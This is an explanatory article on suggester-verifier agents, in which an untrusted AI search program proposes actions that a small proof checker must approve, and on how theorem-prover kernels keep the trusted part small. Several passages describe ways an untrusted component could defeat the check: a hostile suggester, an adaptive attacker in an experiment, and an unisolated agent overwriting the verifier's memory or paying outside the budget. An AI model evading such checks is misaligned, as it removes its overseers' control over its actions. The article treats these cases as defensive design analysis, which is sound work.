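# Suggester-verifier agents: an untrusted proposer and a small proof checker

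## What problem is the design meant to solve?

A suggester-verifier agent is a theoretical design for an AI system that takes a proposed action only when it has a formal proof that the action is at least as good as some default. The suggester, a search program of any complexity, proposes the action and supplies the proof. The verifier, a small program, checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the suggester. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default action, which comes from a rule called the fallback policy. The design belongs to the study of self-improving AI, where the proposed action is often a change to the agent's own code.

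### Judging a successor

An AI system that can write programs can, in principle, rewrite itself or build another agent to carry on its work. I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that this might start a feedback loop, with each machine designing a better one. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that people may therefore never write a superintelligent program themselves, but may instead write a generally intelligent one that goes on to produce it. The outcome would then depend on how well that first program judged its successors.

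A parent agent cannot judge a successor smarter than itself by working out what it would do in every situation. If the parent could compute all of the successor's choices in advance, it would already know what to do in each case, and the successor would not be smarter. Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents more intelligent than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein note that present-day methods could verify that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would have far more room for strategies that nobody had listed. The parent therefore has to show something about all the actions its successor might take without knowing which ones it will take.

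Testing is of limited help. The same agenda cites an experiment, described by Bird and Layzell in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm's solution used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that one needs a formal understanding of why a system should work, as well as good behaviour in tests. But the example also shows a limit of formal methods. A proof about that circuit would also have started from a model of it, and if the model left out the radio, a valid proof could have had a false conclusion.

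Powerful search is useful in a self-improving agent because it finds things the agent's designers would not have thought of. For the same reason, the designers cannot verify the search by inspecting how it works. It might contain a mistake, or it might be optimizing for something other than what they intended. The suggester-verifier design handles both problems in the same way. It uses the search without trusting it, and the verifier checks only the proof, regardless of where the proof came from.

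In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares relate the design's two parts to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The check and the fallback policy are meant to make the AI almost certainly not destructive. The fallback can be as modest as "do nothing", which will not solve any of the world's problems but is unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester is meant to make the AI probably beneficial, so the designers choose one that they have reason to hope will improve on the fallback, though they do not rely on it to do so.

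The case for requiring formal proof is that people often turn to formal logic when they want extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software, and an AI system about to alter itself might need comparable confidence. Nearly all reasoning about the world is uncertain, and Fallenstein and Soares admit that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about its whole environment by formal logic. They defend this approach as a starting point because the agent would be examining largely source code, which is much better suited to logic than the physical world is.

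### Finding a proof and checking one

The design relies on proofs being much quicker to check than to find, provided that they are formal. Similarly, a jigsaw puzzle can take days to put together but only a moment to check.

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are its starting sentences, and rules of inference, which allow new sentences to follow from old ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, both must be mechanical, meaning that an algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a list of sentences in which every line is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Here is one in a toy theory about a water tank:

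1. The valve is closed. (axiom)
2. If the valve is closed, the tank will not overflow. (axiom)
3. The tank will not overflow. (from lines 1 and 2)

The only rule used is modus ponens, which lets us derive "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". To check the proof, a program looks up lines 1 and 2 in the list of axioms. For line 3, it confirms that line 2 has the form "if..., then...", with line 1 in the first gap and line 3 in the second. The program only compares symbols, so it needs no knowledge of valves or tanks. A proof with a million lines would take longer to check, but each line would be checked in the same way.

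The proof was easy to find here because the theory has only two axioms. Serious theories can have infinitely many, generated by patterns, and a searcher faces an enormous choice at every step. The crudest method generates all possible proofs in order of size until it finds the right one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, notes that this takes time exponential in the size of the proof. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, strings of 100 symbols, and the checker has to read only one of them.

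Researchers have long asked whether a cleverer search could close most of that gap. Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n when the best possible machine determines whether a formula has a proof n symbols long. He could show only that it grows at least in proportion to n. If it grew as slowly as n or n², he wrote, machines could take over all of the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms, and he thought such slow growth quite possible. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says one can see this letter as the first formulation of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

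The difference is starker if there is no limit on the length of the proof. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for whether something is a proof with a test for whether a sentence is a theorem, meaning that it has a proof. Theories of ordinary strength have the first test but usually not the second. A program that lists proofs will eventually reach a proof of any given theorem, but if the sentence has no proof, the program will run forever, and no general method can tell in advance which will happen. An agent that waited for its suggester to finish might therefore wait forever, which is reason enough to give it a fallback policy.

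### What the proof has to be about

A valid proof is useful to the agent only if it proves something relevant, and the design uses two concepts from decision theory to define what is relevant. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose repairing a machine succeeds with probability 0.9, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. The repair has an expected utility of 0.9, so it is the better choice if leaving the machine alone is worth 0.5 for certain.

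Fallenstein and Soares write EU(o, a) for the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. The suggester has to prove that EU(o, a) is at least as large as the expected utility of the fallback action. This statement is called the target theorem. In their model, an action includes the internal state in which it leaves the agent, so rewriting the agent's code or leaving it unchanged is a choice of action, just as moving a robot arm is.

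The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory. It never has to calculate EU, which could be hopelessly difficult, because one can often prove how two quantities compare without knowing either. For example, if two delivery routes are identical except that one avoids a toll, that route is at least as good as the other, whatever the traffic turns out to be. The suggester's task is to find arguments of this kind in much less obvious cases.

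The definition of EU contains essentially all of the agent's model of its environment. It is therefore a large part of the specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe or good. The verifier assumes that definition is correct.

### Provable and true

If the valve in the toy example has jammed open, the three-line proof is still valid, but its conclusion may well be false. A proof checker deals only with provability, which is a relation between a sentence and a theory, whereas truth depends on how things are. Two properties of theories describe how closely provability matches truth.

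A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if the verifier used one, a suggester that found the contradiction could give a valid proof for any proposal, and the verifier would accept it.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. (People also call a checker sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A sound checker can work with an unsound theory, as in the tank example.) Soundness implies consistency, but not the reverse. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem provides an example. It states that a consistent theory T containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to T cannot produce a contradiction, because deriving one would amount to proving in T that T is consistent. The enlarged theory is consistent but unsound, since it proves its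 false axiom. An agent that relied on it could run forever without meeting a contradiction and still accept a proposal on false grounds.

This is why Fallenstein and Soares argue from the belief that the theorems of the theory T are true. Anyone who holds that belief has reason to believe that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. Their usual choice for T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than strong enough for ordinary mathematics.

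A statement can also be true without being provable. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent theory of this kind leaves some sentences that it can neither prove nor refute, and some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this does not mean nobody could ever prove them, since another theory can always prove the missing sentence, if only by taking it as an axiom. But a verifier works with one theory at a time, so if a proposal is better than the fallback and T has no proof of this, the agent rejects it. Its designers could add axioms to T to license more proposals, but they would then have to believe those axioms too.

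Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number, which turns the claim "φ is provable in the theory T" into a claim about numbers that T itself can reason about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes this claim as □φ. Suppose an agent examines a successor built like itself, and φ is, for example, "this action is at least as good as the default". The agent can see that the successor will act only on proofs, which gives it □φ. But the agent needs φ itself, and by Löb's theorem T can prove "if □φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ.

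### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber, at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, released the first version of his paper in September 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that may change any of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving what he called a "target theorem", which states that the change would raise its expected utility. Checking is almost trivial because the programs that search for proofs can lengthen a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append this axiom" or "apply this rule to these lines", and so cannot add an invalid step.

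The next contribution was *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work substantially with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and further at another in April 2013. An agent "tiles" if it approves building a very similar agent with similar goals, which can then approve another, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The difficulty, as described in LessWrong's short entry on the subject, is how the original agent can trust later ones to keep goals similar to its own.

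In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares named the suggester-verifier architecture and gave it the form described here. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports that AGI-14, a conference on artificial general intelligence, accepted their paper that May. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that the architecture is very similar to a Gödel machine, and they show that the two become essentially the same if the fallback policy itself uses a suggester and a verifier to choose later actions. They made explicit the division of trust between an intelligent suggester that nobody fully relies on and a simple verifier that checks it.

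Some later systems keep Gödel's name but no longer require a proof. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) says it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, and its system instead tests each change to its own code on programming benchmarks. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an evaluator scores new versions of an agent. At set checkpoints, another evaluator can take over if it does better on trusted examples.

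## How does the agent choose an action, and what is guaranteed?

The model that Fallenstein and Soares published in 2014 covers a single decision. The agent makes one observation and takes one action, and everything that happens later counts as a consequence of that action. The model has six parts:

- A finite set of possible observations. The letter o stands for the one the agent makes.
- A finite set of possible actions. The letter a stands for any one of them.
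- A function EU, which assigns each pair (o, a) an expected utility between 0 and 1.
- A fallback policy, which assigns each observation a default action, fallback(o).
- A theory T, such as ZFC, which settles what counts as a proof.
- A suggester, a deterministic algorithm that takes o as its input and returns either an error value or an action a together with a proof.

The proof must be a proof in T of the target theorem for that observation and that action:

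EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

The whole agent then fits into a few lines:

```
agent(o):
    default = fallback(o)
    result = suggester(o)
    if result is an action a with a valid proof in T
            of "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default)":
        take a
    else:
        take default
```

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) calls agents of this kind "meliorizing" because they try to improve on a default. The text refers to proving "more" expected utility than the default, but the formula has the same ≥ sign, so a tie is enough. The suggester therefore always has something it can prove. It can propose the default action itself, since any number is at least as large as itself.

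The verifier must construct the target theorem itself from the observation, the default action and the proposed action. If the suggester could choose the theorem, it could submit any action with a valid proof that 1 = 1. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) gives a three-line version of the program in which the verifier receives these three inputs separately from the proof. In this version, the suggester also receives the default action, which its proposal must match or beat.

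### A function that nobody has to compute

The suggester and the fallback policy have to be programs that run, but EU only needs a definition.

According to Soares, the definition of EU(o, a) should express E[U | O = o, do(A := a)]. This is the expected value of U, the utility of the final outcome, assuming that the agent has observed o and that its action is set to a. The "do" means that the expectation reflects the effects of the action, not what the action would be a sign of. Suppose a greenhouse's records show that the heater mostly ran at full power on the coldest nights, when the most plants died. Someone who learns that the heater is on full should expect a bad night. But turning the heater up does not make the night colder, so an expectation calculated with "do" does not treat full power as evidence of a cold night.

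If an action brings a small extra benefit in every possible outcome and changes nothing else, the suggester can cancel the common part from both sides of the target theorem, as with the two delivery routes. EU might be a function that no program could compute, for instance because some outcome depends on whether another program ever stops. The verifier would still work, since it only checks the proof line by line.

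This restricts the suggester, which can use a fact about the world in a proof only if the fact follows from the definition of EU. If the definition doesn't determine how quickly a greenhouse cools, no proof can rely on the rate.

### The two cases

Let c be the action that the agent takes after observing o. The code can end in two ways.

Suppose first that the agent took the default. Then c is fallback(o), so EU(o, c) and EU(o, fallback(o)) are the same number.

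Now suppose that the agent took the suggester's proposal. The code allows this only if the verifier has accepted a proof of "EU(o, c) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))". If the verifier accepts only valid proofs, then T proves this sentence. If T is also sound, then the sentence is true.

Either way, EU(o, c) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)). This guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, as measured by EU. Since this holds for each observation, it also holds on average under any probability distribution over observations.

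Löb's theorem blocks the last step of the second case when an agent tries to make the same argument inside T about a successor that also uses T.

The guarantee covers expected utility, not the actual outcome. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.50 for certain, and another action is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. If the suggester proves that this gamble has an expected utility of 0.60, the agent will take it, and four times in ten it will get the worst possible result. Whoever writes the utility function has to prevent this by choosing the numbers well. If 0 stands for a catastrophe, the fallback of doing nothing should perhaps be worth 0.99, and the agent would then reject the gamble.

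Another way to rule out such gambles is to change the target theorem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that make payments and bookings on someone's behalf. Before each operation, the agent must prove that agreed constraints, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros, will hold throughout the operation in every case the model allows. Even a small modelled chance of overspending blocks the proof. But the theorem doesn't compare the booking with any alternative, so a pointless booking within the budget can pass.

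### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent controls a greenhouse overnight. Its fallback policy is to leave the heater at a fixed setting, which has an expected utility of 0.50. The table shows what happens with three suggestions.

| Proposal | EU of the proposal | Proof | What the agent does | EU of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only during the coldest hours | 0.80 | None | Takes the default | 0.50 |
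| Keep the setting but switch to a cheaper electricity rate | 0.55 | Valid | Takes the proposal | 0.55 |
| Turn the heater off | 0.10 | Invalid | Takes the default | 0.50 |

The first proposal is the best, but the suggester failed to prove it, perhaps because a proof would need a long argument about heat loss. The agent therefore gives up a gain of 0.30. Because the suggester gets only one attempt per decision, a sensible one would have sent the second proposal instead.

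The proof for the cheaper rate works by cancelling. According to the definition of EU, the plants fare the same under either rate on every possible night, and the lower bill adds 0.05. The agent can accept this proof without learning that the two expected utilities are 0.55 and 0.50.

The suggester's proof for the third proposal cites "the greenhouse never freezes" as an axiom. T has no such axiom, so the checker rejects that line, and would do so even if the proposed action were excellent.

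Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, gives a working software example of the same pattern. Each proposal is a change to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and must come with a proof that it extends the interpreter without changing its existing behavior. One accepted change lets a number act as multiplication when it comes first in a list, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. Another proposal would double every numeric result. The required proof does not exist, so the checker rejects it.

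### Why the suggester's size and motives do not matter

The two-case argument covers every possible output of the suggester, so it holds regardless of the suggester's length, training or aims. If the suggester printed random symbols, the agent would almost always take the default. Even if it were a brilliant program designed to ruin the agent, the verifier would either reject its output, and the agent would take the default, or accept a proof that the proposed action is at least as good as the default.

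The designers can make the suggester a thousand times larger without redoing any of the safety argument, whereas a larger program is normally harder to vouch for. So Amin allows the suggester to be a person, a language model or a search procedure. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a longer theorem, for a system that handles many requests while the world changes, and they also assume nothing about how the agent produces its requests or proofs.

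Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, tested the accept-or-fall-back rule on control problems such as running a household battery. Their verifier simulates the proposed steps and checks them against hard constraints, whereas the 2014 design would check a formal proof. A trusted solver supplies the fallback. A language model with 12 billion parameters broke the constraints in 98% of episodes when it acted directly. With the verifier in place, none of the six models tested, including this one, caused a violation.

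The experimenters also built an attacker that knew the verifier, the costs and the dynamics of the system, and that replanned at every step to cause as many violations as it could. When it controlled the system directly, it caused violations in every episode. With the verifier in place, the system fell back on the solver at every step, so the attacker caused no violations, though the system lost the speed it would have gained from good proposals. The proof predicts this result, since the experimenters counted violations of the same constraints that the verifier enforces. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rule works as designed when the model is right, but it gives little information about what happens when the model is wrong.

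The check has to be exact. Zhou and colleagues consider replacing it with a learned score that is accurate to within some small error. An action just below the safety threshold could then score just above it, and the argument would no longer hold for every suggester. Rare errors might be tolerable with a harmless suggester, but a hostile one could search for them.

This assumes that the suggester can affect the world only through the proposal it returns. In the 2014 model that is true by definition, because the suggester is an algorithm with an output. A real program might open a network connection or overwrite the verifier's memory. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore list isolation as a separate assumption. They suggest running the agent in a sandbox that has no access to the checking system's files, memory or credentials. The sandbox's only network route, if the contract allows one, is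 to the provider of the agent's model. Without isolation, an agent could prove that each payment it requests is within the budget and then make another payment directly.

Even a well-isolated suggester chooses which provable action to propose, and the guarantee does not prevent it from choosing a poor one.

### What people still have to trust

The checker's code must accept only valid proofs and also build the right target theorem, so the trusted part is larger than the phrase "trust only the verifier" suggests. Mistakes in the theorem can be easy to miss. For example, Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof that every state the model allows during an operation satisfies the constraints. If the model allows no states for some operation, this is automatically true, and the agent could get approval for an operation that the model doesn't cover. So they also require a proof that the model allows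 at least one state.

The checker also depends on other software. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote verified checkers for the results of automatic solvers, under a rule that nobody trusts any agent, solver or translation by default. Users still had to trust the compilers, a few parsers, the specifications and the kernels at the core of the proof checkers. A parser turns text into the formula that the checker works on, so if it misreads the text, the checker may correctly approve a proof of the wrong statement.

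The guarantee also relies on the soundness of the theory T, though strictly it needs only T's target theorems to be true. A false theorem about a remote part of set theory would do no harm if no false target theorem followed from it. But it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the target theorems are true without being confident that T is sound.

We can prove that a theory is sound only by assuming something more. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, work with higher-order logic (HOL), a theory that several theorem provers use. They start from a computer-checked theorem that whatever HOL proves is true under every interpretation that makes its axioms true. To get from there to "if HOL proves it, it is true", they assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove one exists.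 Most set theorists are comfortable with this assumption, but it is stronger than the assumptions of HOL itself.

Fallenstein and Kumar's method also covers theories extended with new definitions, but not with arbitrary new axioms, which can make a sound theory unsound. This is a good reason to describe the world through the definition of EU, as the 2014 model does, instead of adding axioms such as "the supplier never cuts the power". A definition can still define the wrong function, but it cannot make T prove falsehoods about the function it defines.

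Suppose the greenhouse's cheaper electricity rate lets the supplier cut the power on very cold nights, and the person who defined EU did not know this. If the power goes off with probability 0.4 and all the plants then die, for a utility of 0, the true expected utility is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. The proof is still valid, T is still sound, and the checker has worked correctly, but the agent's choice has a true expected utility 0.17 lower than its fallback's. For the guarantee to hold in practice, EU has to be right about both how the world works and what people want.

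Ciliberto and colleagues divide this problem into fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means that the system's records continue to describe the world correctly. It fails if, for example, a hotel sends a genuine confirmation but later cancels the room, because the record still shows a booking. Adequacy means that people have the protection they intended whenever the records are correct and satisfy the formal constraints. Their theorem about safety in the world assumes both. They show how to establish both for a payment ledger, provided that the payment provider never charges more than the limit on each payment. The parties must get that guarantee from the provider, because no proof about the ledger can establish it.

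Specifications were already the obstacle in 2017, when Kumar and Fallenstein called proofs about AI systems "premature" because it was still unclear what to prove. AI has since made proofs and checkers much easier to write, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that people should now focus on the specifications.

The two-case argument also relies on the hardware doing what the code says, and a memory fault could send the agent down the wrong branch. Soares allows for cosmic rays and other failures when an agent programs a successor by including the chance of failure in the expected utility of doing so. The agent can't deal with faults in its own verifier this way, since the faulty machine would be checking the proof.

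Finally, the agent needs a time limit. The 2014 definition assumes the suggester is an algorithm that returns something, but a search for a proof may go on forever. A clock outside the suggester's control should stop it after a fixed time, and the agent should treat a missing answer as an error. The verifier also needs a limit, because the suggester could return a proof too long to check in a reasonable time. Neither limit weakens the guarantee, since they can only make the agent take the default more often. The fallback policy must also produce its action in time.

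Even when a slow suggester finishes, the observation it started from may be out of date. To deal with this, Ciliberto and colleagues run a default control routine repeatedly while the agent prepares its proof. Each request specifies the observation it relies on and the number of control steps, n, for which it should stay valid. The agent must prove that the operation is safe from every state the system could have reached in up to n steps. The request expires after n steps, and an accepted proof authorizes the operation only once. A larger n gives the agent more time to search but makes the theorem harder to prove, because more could have changed since the observation.

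## How do theorem provers keep the trusted part small?

A theorem prover is a program that helps people construct formal proofs and checks them. Its search procedures can be long and intricate, and a mistake in any of them might make it accept a false sentence as a theorem. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) reports a remark by J Moore, co-creator of the automatic prover NQTHM. Moore said that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the program.

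Theorem provers have two established ways to keep the trusted part small, both decades older than the suggester-verifier agent. Each puts all the logical trust in a small piece of code, the kernel or checker, so the rest of the prover can be any size.

### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Robin Milner built a proof checker at Stanford in 1972 and named it LCF after the logic it used, the Logic of Computable Functions. Users stated a goal and broke it into subgoals with a fixed set of commands. According to *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015), users could not add their own commands, and large proofs could fill the computer's roughly one megabyte of memory. Users also had to trust that the built-in commands were correct.

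Milner dealt with all of this in a successor, Edinburgh LCF, by using the type system of a programming language. Types sort values into kinds, such as numbers and pieces of text, and a type checker rejects any program that mixes them up. Milner added a type for theorems and made it abstract, which means that only a few chosen functions can create values of that type. Those functions are the axioms and rules of inference, and they form the kernel. For the water-tank theory, a kernel could look like this:

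```
module Kernel:
    abstract type Theorem      # only this module can create one

    axiom(s):
        if s is in the list of axioms: return Theorem(s)
        else: fail

    modus_ponens(t1, t2):
        if t1 is "A" and t2 is "if A, then B": return Theorem(B)
        else: fail
```

Code outside the module can call the two functions but has no other way to get a theorem:

```
t1 = axiom("the valve is closed")
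t2 = axiom("if the valve is closed, the tank will not overflow")
t3 = modus_ponens(t1, t2)            # works
t4 = Theorem("the tank is empty")    # rejected by the type checker
```

A search program of any length can run on top of this kernel. Every theorem it produces is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier theorems, so a proof of it must exist.

Milner called these search programs tactics. A tactic takes a goal and returns subgoals and a function that should turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. For the goal "the tank will not overflow", a tactic might return the subgoal "the valve is closed" and a function that applies modus ponens. A badly written tactic might return a hopeless subgoal, or a function that proves something other than what the user wanted, but it can't produce a theorem that has no proof. Milner pointed out that users could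 therefore write tactics freely, "even invalid ones".

A tactic corresponds to the suggester, and the kernel to the part of the verifier that checks proofs. But a tactic runs inside the same program as the kernel. The type system stops it from forging a theorem but not from running forever, and a loophole in the type system would let it forge theorems too. This protection may be enough for a mathematician's own tactics. With a hostile suggester, it seems safer to run the search in a separate program and pass only the finished proof to the kernel.

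Edinburgh LCF can't do that as it stands, because it keeps theorems but discards their proofs to save memory. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer erasing the early steps of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for later ones.

Under this design, a new algorithm has to build each result out of the kernel's rules, which is usually more complicated than programming the algorithm directly and sometimes much slower. Researchers rebuilt the main methods of NQTHM as a tactic in HOL, a descendant of LCF, but Gordon says the result could not compete with ACL2, NQTHM's successor, in generality or performance. By 2015 people had been arguing for at least 20 years about whether the extra assurance was worth the slowdown. Even so, many provers, perhaps most, descend from Milner's design.

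### Proofs that anyone can check

The other approach is to keep the proof and let a separate program check it. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, credit the idea to N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1968. A prover meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs, which may themselves take up several megabytes. Simpson (1998), in *Barendregt's ideas on "computational f.o.m."*, reported that Barendregt was already using this name in January 1998. Barendregt (2007) explains in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* that the checker has to be simple enough for people to check themselves. Otherwise it would need another tool to check it, and that tool would need checking too.

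Lean, a programming language and theorem prover, can export its proofs so that other programs can check them. Lean (2026) lists a reference proof checker, or kernel, in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself. A reader who distrusts all of them can write another without knowing how the prover found its proofs.

Full proofs can be enormous. Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean, takes up 5.9 gigabytes in the format independent checkers read, according to Lean's Kernel Arena, a website that tests and times these checkers.

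Proofs that depend on long computations are especially awkward, because a proof that recorded every step would be about as long as the computation. For example, one proof of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map, checks 633 configurations, and this involves millions of cases. Many provers avoid recording every step by letting the kernel do certain calculations itself. The proof can then state an equation, and the kernel works out whether it holds. Barendregt and Wiedijk call this the Poincaré Principle. They admit that it is somewhat at odds with the demand for a simple checker, but they think it is justifiable because the basic steps of computation are simple too.

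Sometimes a better proof avoids an infeasible computation. Pollack gives the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing its value at 100 is hopeless. We can still prove that this value minus itself is 0, because n − n = 0 for every n.

The two designs are fairly easy to combine. Harrison notes in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that an LCF-style prover produces a full proof, but the proof exists only while the kernel is checking it. Making the kernel record each step is straightforward.

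| | LCF design | De Bruijn criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What people trust | The kernel and the language that protects its theorem type | The independent checker and the software that runs it |
| What the prover stores | Theorems | Theorems and their full proofs |
| Main cost | Every search procedure must build its results from kernel rules | Proof files can be huge, and someone has to check them again |
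| How a doubter rechecks a result | By running the prover again | By running any checker on the file |

### How small are real kernels?

HOL Light, Harrison's prover for higher-order logic, has a kernel of about 400 lines of OCaml code. The kernel is short because the logic is simple. It has ten rules of inference, such as "from s = t and t = u, conclude s = u", plus three axioms and two ways of introducing definitions. Even "and", "or" and "not" are defined from equality. Much larger programs run on top of this kernel. In 2014, Thomas Hales's project used HOL Light and Isabelle, another LCF-style prover, to finish checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. A panel of 12 referees had been unable to check the proof fully.

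Lean's kernel is much bigger. When Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked how many lines people have to trust, Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 for the official kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for each of two independent checkers. He warned that some of this might be wrong, and that it isn't entirely clear where the kernel ends. Counts also depend on whether they include imported modules. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* puts the core of one Rust checker for Lean at over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports.

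According to van Doorn, Lean's developers did not try to make its kernel as small as possible, and a checker needs various optimizations to process Mathlib in a reasonable time. This weakens the case for trusting a checker by reading its code, because one careful person can study 400 lines closely much more easily than 20,000.

Independent checkers make up for some of this. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, argues that tests are of limited use against errors that let a kernel accept a false theorem. Such errors are rare and tend to be in places the developer never thought to test. Another programmer working from the rules might not overlook the same case. An invalid proof gets past two checkers only if both are wrong about it.

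In late November 2026 the Kernel Arena had 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and one in TeX, a typesetting system. The arena runs them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The fastest checked Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time, compared with almost 34 minutes for the official kernel. However, the 36 checkers are not all independent, because several are variants of the same program, and programmers who copy each other's designs can copy each other's mistakes.

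### Verifying the kernel itself

A kernel is a program, so people can try to prove it correct. They need to show that the logic is sound and that the code implements that logic.

Harrison did much of the work of verifying HOL Light's kernel in HOL Light itself. He described the kernel's functions inside the logic, following the OCaml code closely. He then gave every sentence a meaning in terms of sets and proved that the rules derive only true sentences from true sentences, which implies that the logic is consistent.

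Harrison's proof rules out errors in renaming variables in his model of the kernel. Almost all the bugs in the code of HOL Light and its relatives had been of this type. For example, "some number y differs from x" is true whatever number x is. If a program carelessly replaces x with y, it gets "some number y differs from y", which is false.

Harrison calls his verification imperfect, and it left out the rules for definitions. This gap was significant because HOL's first definition rules had looked obviously correct until two people independently noticed that they could introduce a contradiction. Harrison also had to model some features of OCaml by hand, and his proof did not cover the compiled program.

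In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled the first gap and part of the second. They proved that the logic remains sound with definitions and produced a version of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software. A chain of proofs connects the meaning of HOL's sentences to its rules, the rules to a set of kernel functions, and those functions to the CakeML code. They did this in HOL4, another prover for the same logic.

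*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes Candle, a complete prover modelled on HOL Light, with a verified kernel. LCF-style provers usually rely on the type system of their programming language to ensure that only the kernel can create theorems. Abrahamsson and his co-workers instead proved directly that this holds for Candle, whatever code a user runs on top. They then used the CakeML compiler, which is proved to produce machine code that behaves like the source program. They finally proved that everything Candle's machine code presents as a theorem is true according to the formal meaning of higher-order logic.

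Abrahamsson applied the same method to a separate checker that reads proofs from a file, so both designs above now have versions verified to this level. He and Magnus Myreen also added a fast, verified computation rule to Candle's kernel, which makes long calculations more practical while keeping the kernel trustworthy.

Candle's users don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust, among other things, the HOL4 kernel that checked all these proofs, the formal description of the processor, and the processor itself. Pollack argued in 1997 that some trust of this kind would always be needed, because the proof that a checker works is too long to read, so we need a checker to believe it, and any checker runs on a physical machine whose behavior has to be tested by experiment. He still thought that verification clearly makes systems more reliable, and he recommended rechecking important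 proofs on different compilers and processors, since it would be hard to believe that independent platforms had made the same mistake.

Harrison considers a similar worry, that a bug in HOL Light might have let through a false proof of HOL Light's own correctness. He thinks a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would be unlikely to show up in that one proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, which uses a similar logic but has very different code.

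Lean is behind Candle here. *Lean4Lean* aims to verify its own checker, but in January 2026 *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) reported that nobody had yet formalized a proof that Lean's logic is sound.

### Why this does not contradict Gödel

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that HOL, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency. Harrison got around this in two ways. In the following, ∞ is the axiom of infinity, which says that there are infinitely many basic objects, and Con(X) means "X is consistent":

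- HOL proves Con(HOL without ∞).
- HOL with an extra axiom I proves Con(HOL).

To prove that a logic is consistent, Harrison needed a collection of sets large enough to interpret all of the logic's types. Without the axiom of infinity (∞), he could interpret the basic objects as a set with one member and the truth values as a set with two. Every other type is built from these by taking functions from one type to another, so every type is finite. They all fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL provides.

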